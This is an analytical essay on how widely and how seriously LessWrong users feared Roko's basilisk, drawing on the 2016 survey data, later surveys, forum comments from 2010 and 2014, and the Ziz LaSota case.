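Of the 804 people who had worried, 711, or 88 per cent, reported worrying for an hour or less, and the other 93 for a day or longer. Twenty-five people, or 1.6 per cent of everyone who answered, reported a week or more. JD wrote that 93.8 per cent of those who had worried did so for no more than an hour, but that figure mistakenly includes the 714 who had not worried at all.

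JD's main point still holds after the correction, since most of the worry was still very short. But the correction nearly doubles the share of worriers who worried for more than an hour, from about 6 per cent to about 12 per cent.

The answers about anxiety and time do not fit together well. While 79 per cent said they had never felt any anxiety, only 47 per cent said they had spent no time worrying, so at least about 470 people seem to have reported worry but no anxiety. Most likely they took "worrying about the Basilisk" to include thinking it over. Of the 804 people who reported spending some time worrying, 535 chose a few seconds or a minute, about as long as it takes to read the argument and look for the flaw. If people did count time spent thinking, the anxiety question is the better guide to how many were upset, and the shortest times in the table should not count as distress.

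The longest times are uncertain for a different reason. Six people reported nine months or more, and the same number claimed to have read all of a story that did not exist. There is no way to tell from the survey whether some or all of the six who reported the longest times were joking, or whether they were the most badly affected people in the sample.

The last question on worry was whether people were currently worrying about the basilisk. Of 1,611 people, 29 (1.8 per cent) were, 60 (3.7 per cent) were only because they worried about everything, and 1,522 (94.5 per cent) were not. JD took this as further evidence that such anxiety was mostly short-lived. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* says the survey shows "non-negligible ongoing concern".

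Both readings are defensible. Eighty-nine people is not negligible, especially six years after the post. But "ongoing" suggests a more lasting worry than most of them described. Only 25 respondents had ever worried for as long as a week, so most of the 89 had not been worrying for long, unless many of them skipped the question about time. JD suspected that the survey had unsettled a few people by repeating the words "Basilisk" and "worry". JD's reading fits the great majority of respondents, but not the small group whose worry lasted for weeks or longer.

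### Autism, anxiety disorders and OCD

The survey also asked about mental health, so JD could check Slate's remark about autism. Autistic respondents were more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk. The difference was much larger for people with anxiety disorders, and especially for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with schizophrenia seemed less likely to have been anxious. This surprised JD, who thought the small number of cases might explain it.

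JD's comparison tests Slate's remark only indirectly, because the remark was about believing in the basilisk and the comparison was about feeling anxious. The groups were also small. *2014 Survey Results*, which drew on about as many people as answered the 2016 anxiety question, reported 30 respondents with a formal diagnosis of OCD and 76 who had diagnosed themselves, compared with 98 and 168 for autism. If the 2016 proportions were similar, a few people could noticeably change the result for OCD.

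The direction of the finding is still plausible. People with OCD often have intrusive thoughts that they cannot dismiss even when they know the thoughts are unreasonable, and an argument that thinking about a threat adds to the danger seems likely to produce such thoughts. This would also explain how someone could be anxious about the basilisk without accepting Roko's reasoning.

### Donations to MIRI

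JD also looked into the accusation that MIRI profited from the basilisk. Respondents who said Roko's argument was correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI, and so were those who had ever worried about the basilisk. JD considered the link between worry and donations the strongest evidence in the survey that MIRI gained from the basilisk, though not necessarily through anything MIRI had done.

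The amounts donated are less suspicious. Those who called the argument correct made up about 5 per cent of the respondents and had given $6,601 in total, about 5 per cent of all the money donated in the comparison. The most common donation among people who had worried was ten dollars, far too little to escape the punishment Roko had imagined. People who worried about the basilisk only because they worried about everything gave less on average than everybody else.

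JD argued that only people who already take the dangers of advanced AI seriously are likely to worry about the basilisk, and that these people are also likely to donate to MIRI. The survey could not test this, because respondents who worried about AI might or might not have had the basilisk in mind. JD also warned that a single false answer about money could distort the totals. Even so, JD's explanation is more likely than extortion, given the size of the typical gift. JD challenged anyone who still believed that MIRI was making money through extortion to "put up or shut up" with hard evidence.

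### Later surveys

No later survey is known to have repeated these questions. JD ran another survey in 2017 and announced in *2017 LessWrong Survey* (2017) that some questions had been cut to make room for new ones, but did not mention the basilisk. The survey went offline before its closing date, after about 300 responses. A 2020 attempt drew only 61 responses.

The published results of the 2022 survey (186 respondents) and the 2023 census (558 respondents) include nothing on the basilisk. The 2022 survey did ask whether LessWrong was a cult, and 10 per cent of respondents said yes and 27 per cent maybe. *2024 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2024) invited users to suggest changes to the next survey. *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), which announced the latest one, does not mention the basilisk either. Its organiser had been trying to shorten the survey,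 on advice that people would tolerate at most about 70 questions.

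## First-hand testimony from people who were and were not frightened

The 2016 survey gives a rough count of worried people but little sense of what they feared. LessWrong users' comments from 2010 onwards help show this. They describe several attitudes that outsiders tended to treat as one. A few people believed Roko's argument, others feared it without believing it, and some avoided the subject as a precaution. Other users were not afraid but were patient with people who were.

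### People who were badly upset

The most direct account comes from Roko, who wrote in December 2010 that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas". RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* preserves the rest of the comment, in which he put the probability of the harm he had in mind at about 1 in 500 and insisted that this was not very small.

So even Roko, by then, thought the harm very unlikely, but its severity troubled him. Someone who multiplies a danger's probability by its severity can be seriously afraid of something they don't expect to happen, and many LessWrong users had learned to reason this way.

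Roko also explained that month that he had posted the material without thinking it through, and had later realised he had said more than he should. He had discussed it by email with Yudkowsky and one other person. Another user had already objected that Roko's change of mind was weak support for Yudkowsky's view of the danger, because Roko seemed to have reached it after talking to Yudkowsky. That is a fair point about the danger, but Roko's regret was still real.

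The emails to RationalWiki are second-hand evidence. In a 2014 LessWrong discussion of Slate's article, the editor who started RationalWiki's page on the basilisk said LessWrong readers had been writing in, "obsessing and worried" about an idea they knew was silly and could not discuss on LessWrong. The editor wrote the page because answering people individually "doesn't scale", and said no such emails had arrived since.

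Nobody has published the emails or said how many there were. The editor was also a critic of the ban and had some interest in showing that it had hurt people. But the editor volunteered that the emails had stopped, which a critic trying to exaggerate the distress would be unlikely to do. They may have stopped because the page reassured people, or because worried readers could now find the counterarguments without writing to anyone.

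The people who wrote these emails were afraid of something they did not believe. Another user in the same discussion described a milder version of this. The user had always considered the probability of hell "ludicrously tiny", but felt as if the probability had gone up after reading the sermon on hell in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*.

In the comments on Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a user mentioned "the person who was hideously upset by the basilisk". Slate's remark might suggest that this man was autistic, but the user had the impression that he was not, and that he had extremely strong emotions and a tendency to anxiety and obsession. The user seemed to have only one such person in mind and did not say how they knew about him. He could well be the same person as the colleague whose nightmares Roko had reported in 2010.

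Someone replied that such strong emotions proved the man was autistic, apparently confusing him with Yudkowsky. The LessWrong user Gwern had complained about this sort of confidence. LessWrong's wiki page, *Roko's basilisk*, quotes Gwern as saying that "only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously". Gwern also found it funny that people who knew nobody affected were so sure who was affected and how, even while "talking to counterexamples", meaning people who did not fit their claims.

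The weakest evidence is a rumour, repeated in the New York Observer's 2012 feature on futurists, that moderators removed the discussion after a reader had a nervous breakdown. The feature offered no better source, but it came out two years before Slate's article, so talk of breakdowns did not start with Slate.

### What users argued about in 2010

In July 2010, much of the anger on LessWrong was about the deletion of Roko's post. In one comment, a user demanded the post back and called the risk that had supposedly justified removing it "infinitesimal" and "far-fetched". In another, a user warned that deleting posts for such reasons made the community look like "a bunch of paranoid nutjobs". A user who had saved copies of Roko's posts asked, "Are you going to assassinate me now?" and wondered whether people who would suppress a thought experiment might also bomb Google if they expected it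 to release a dangerous AI.

That user and several others in the discussion had not yet read the deleted post. Their anger is good evidence of how they felt about censorship, but not of how the argument affected people who had read it.

Three other users were more cautious, though none described being frightened themselves. One who had read the post said it "struck me as dangerous" in two ways. One danger was unlikely but extremely bad, and the other was a lesser harm, presumably the nightmares, that had already happened, as the post itself showed. Another user, who had not seen the original thread but claimed to have worked out the idea, urged everyone to stop reading and listed Roko among those who agreed. The third was willing to take Yudkowsky's word that the post was dangerous because Yudkowsky knew far more about AI.

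One user inferred that the readers of Roko's post probably agreed it was dangerous, because nobody had reposted it everywhere. Digg's users had done that with a leaked encryption key after the website removed it. The inference is weak, because the readers of Roko's post might also have stayed quiet out of indifference, respect for Yudkowsky or fear of a ban.

By December, users were trying to count how many people were on each side, and one suggested a poll. Another listed from memory four people who opposed open discussion, including Yudkowsky and Roko, and three who favoured it, including David Gerard and waitingforgodel. Someone else added two names to the second list. These counts covered opinions about whether the idea was safe to discuss and did not record whether it had upset anyone.

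The user who drew up the list blurred this difference by saying that Yudkowsky and the others who thought the idea dangerous had looked at the basilisk and turned to stone. The user also compared them to people with strong immune systems who had still caught an infection. By this comparison, anyone who decides that other people should not read something has been harmed by it.

This user had not understood Roko's post when it appeared and was now unwilling to go back to it, explaining, "I don't want to read a potential basilisk." The user did not claim to find the argument convincing, but avoided the subject as a precaution, relying entirely on the reactions of people they considered rational.

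Another participant thought the expected danger was very low, and the social harm from the dispute greater but still low. They guessed that well over half of users would agree, but thought agreement from people who knew little about the topic shouldn't count for much. They also objected to drawing conclusions from silence, and pointed out that anyone who wanted to know could run a proper poll.

That December, a researcher who had discussed related problems with Roko while working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute said that Roko's post was based on a garbled version of this work. He thought learning about the ideas probably did the great majority of people more harm than good, because of a small chance of a large effect, but he called this estimate unstable. He also said that deleting the post had been a mistake, because it had caused more "freak-out and uncertainty" than anyone had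 anticipated and had led more people to read the material.

This account partly supports the story of a frightened community. There was some alarm on LessWrong in late 2010, but by this account the deletion had caused much of it. The researcher was replying to a user who worried about what moderators might delete next, and he offered to bet $500 against $50 that the moderators would not ban another topic of this kind within 20 months.

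### Jokes and precautions in 2014

By the time Slate's article appeared in July 2014, many users were treating the basilisk as a joke or an embarrassment. In the discussion of the article, one user suggested that anyone worried about basilisks shout insults at "every conceivable supernatural or post-Singularity entity" and see what happened. The user said that the person would become saner if nothing happened, and that the survivors would gain useful data if monsters devoured the person.

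The estimate of fewer than ten believers came from the same discussion. The person who made it thought that more people avoided the subject because of Yudkowsky's reaction. If so, the ban made more people cautious than Roko's argument convinced, but nobody has tested this.

The author added that LessWrong stood out less for worrying about the basilisk than for being "unusually accommodating" towards people who did. An outsider could easily mistake this accommodation for belief, because removing a topic leaves the same gaps in a discussion whether the moderators did it because a few people were upset or because they were frightened themselves.

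The comments in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, from November 2014, are similar in tone. One user warned that anyone who posted about the basilisk would be doomed to a universe where every other post was about it. Another suggested that MIRI raise money by selling plush basilisks, so that whenever outsiders said LessWrong was terrified, users could agree and offer to sell them one. Someone objected that the community's mascot was a paperclip, a reference to the thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

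One user had idealised Yudkowsky "to an unhealthy degree" and was grateful that the affair had helped him see that his favourite writer was human.

At least one question in the thread may have been serious. A user called Omid asked whether refusing to give in to the basilisk because Yudkowsky said so would be enough protection, and what to do if it wasn't. Another user treated the question as serious and answered at length, with reassurances drawn largely from Yudkowsky's own comments.

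### Rejecting Roko's version but not the whole idea

A commenter replying to Bensinger's post agreed that almost nobody accepted Roko's argument exactly as he had presented it, but said that a lot of LessWrong users had found something like it plausible. The commenter therefore called anyone who mocked those users for believing in the basilisk "mistaken, but not completely mistaken". Mocking them for finding the basilisk plausible would be accurate, in the commenter's view, though still unkind.

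In another reply, a user defended this kind of caution as good engineering. The user wrote that programmers should plan for flaws even in code where they see none, and that German nuclear power stations even train office staff to avoid paper cuts. The first commenter answered that programmers find flaws by letting many experts examine the code, whereas the ban had kept people from examining the argument. The other user thought discussing the argument in public was more like running untested code on a critical system.

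Bensinger denied that LessWrong users thought they were at serious risk of blackmail by a future AI. He doubted that even Yudkowsky thought so, and Yudkowsky's views did not represent those of all users. Many users did think acausal trade was possible in principle, which Bensinger did not consider ridiculous. The commenter who alleged panic relied mainly on the ban itself as evidence and conceded that the charge did not apply to all users.

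The ban was one man's decision, so it isn't evidence of what many users found plausible. In the survey, which is better evidence, about one respondent in eight saw a danger in the decision theory behind such ideas. The intermediate view therefore seems right about Yudkowsky and a minority of users, but wrong if it is meant to describe most users. Outsiders had some excuse for the mistake. As one user argued while the ban was in force, it is reasonable to judge a community by its declared policies, even if many members disagree with them.

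A commenter further down the thread suggested why other people found the idea easy to dismiss. The commenter regarded the basilisk much like a purely logical proof of God's existence, and was confident in rejecting it even without being able to find the flaw. If a theory led to the basilisk, that was a reason to give up the theory. Readers who distrust their intuitions and feel obliged to answer every argument can't dismiss the idea this way.

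Someone like that wrote a long LessWrong post in 2023 or later for people who were no longer confident that ignoring the basilisk would keep them safe. The author acknowledged that the site seemed to agree that acausal extortion does not work on humans, but found the reasons inconclusive. The author thought Roko's original AI was unlikely to exist and replaced it with one that only wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can. The author also placed the burden of proof on "those asserting that the basilisk will not torture me".

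This is strong evidence of one person's continuing fear. The author also said that "large numbers of humans" were deeply disturbed by the basilisk, but gave no source. The argument depends on such people existing, because the threat becomes worth making if many are disturbed and some may act on it. An anxious person who reasons like this has a motive to overestimate how many others are anxious.

In a similar exchange, another user offered several counterarguments. One involved a rival AI called "Jason's Hobgoblin" that tortures people on a whim. The user argued that since nobody would change their life to please the Hobgoblin, nobody should do so for the basilisk. The user also said that going round "the anxiety loop" harms mental health. The person who had asked for help thanked them, but withdrew several of their own comments.

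### Ziz LaSota

Ziz LaSota is the best-documented example of a person who took the basilisk seriously, because the evidence includes LaSota's own writing, published under a known name. A blog passage about a coalition of unfriendly AIs, which the New York Times quoted in 2025, shows that LaSota both believed in the threat and feared it, although it was very different from Roko's.

LaSota's case shows that at least one person took such ideas seriously, but not how common the belief was. Reporters examined LaSota's blog because the authorities had linked LaSota's followers to several deaths, so they would have found it whether a hundred other people shared the belief or none did. They had no similar reason to read the blogs of thousands of others who had heard of the basilisk.

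Treating the basilisk as the cause of the deaths would also be a mistake, because LaSota had many other unusual beliefs and most people who have worried about the basilisk have hurt nobody. Dozens of respondents to the 2016 survey called Roko's argument correct, and there is no sign that they had anything in common with the Zizians.

### Who had reasons to keep quiet

For more than five years, the ban removed comments from worried users and from those who wanted to reassure them. The surviving discussions are therefore a poor sample of what people would have written, and complaints about moderation probably make up a larger share of them than they would have without the ban.

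Frightened people had other reasons to stay silent. They could expect mockery, and anyone who accepted the argument might think discussing it would endanger others or increase their own risk. Someone who was merely embarrassed could leave. An absence of frightened comments is therefore weaker evidence of calm than it would be for most subjects.

LessWrong's critics had a better story if the fear was widespread, while its defenders had a reputation to protect. Some defenders were open about this. In the xkcd thread, users discussed how to use the sudden attention to promote MIRI's work, and one asked whether they were trying to improve LessWrong's reputation or MIRI's.

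Witnesses are most credible when they admit something inconvenient to their own side. RationalWiki's editor admitted that the emails had stopped. On the other side, a user in the xkcd thread wanted Yudkowsky to laugh the matter off and drafted a short apology for him to post. Even there, the user acknowledged that some members had taken the basilisk seriously and "got upset about it".
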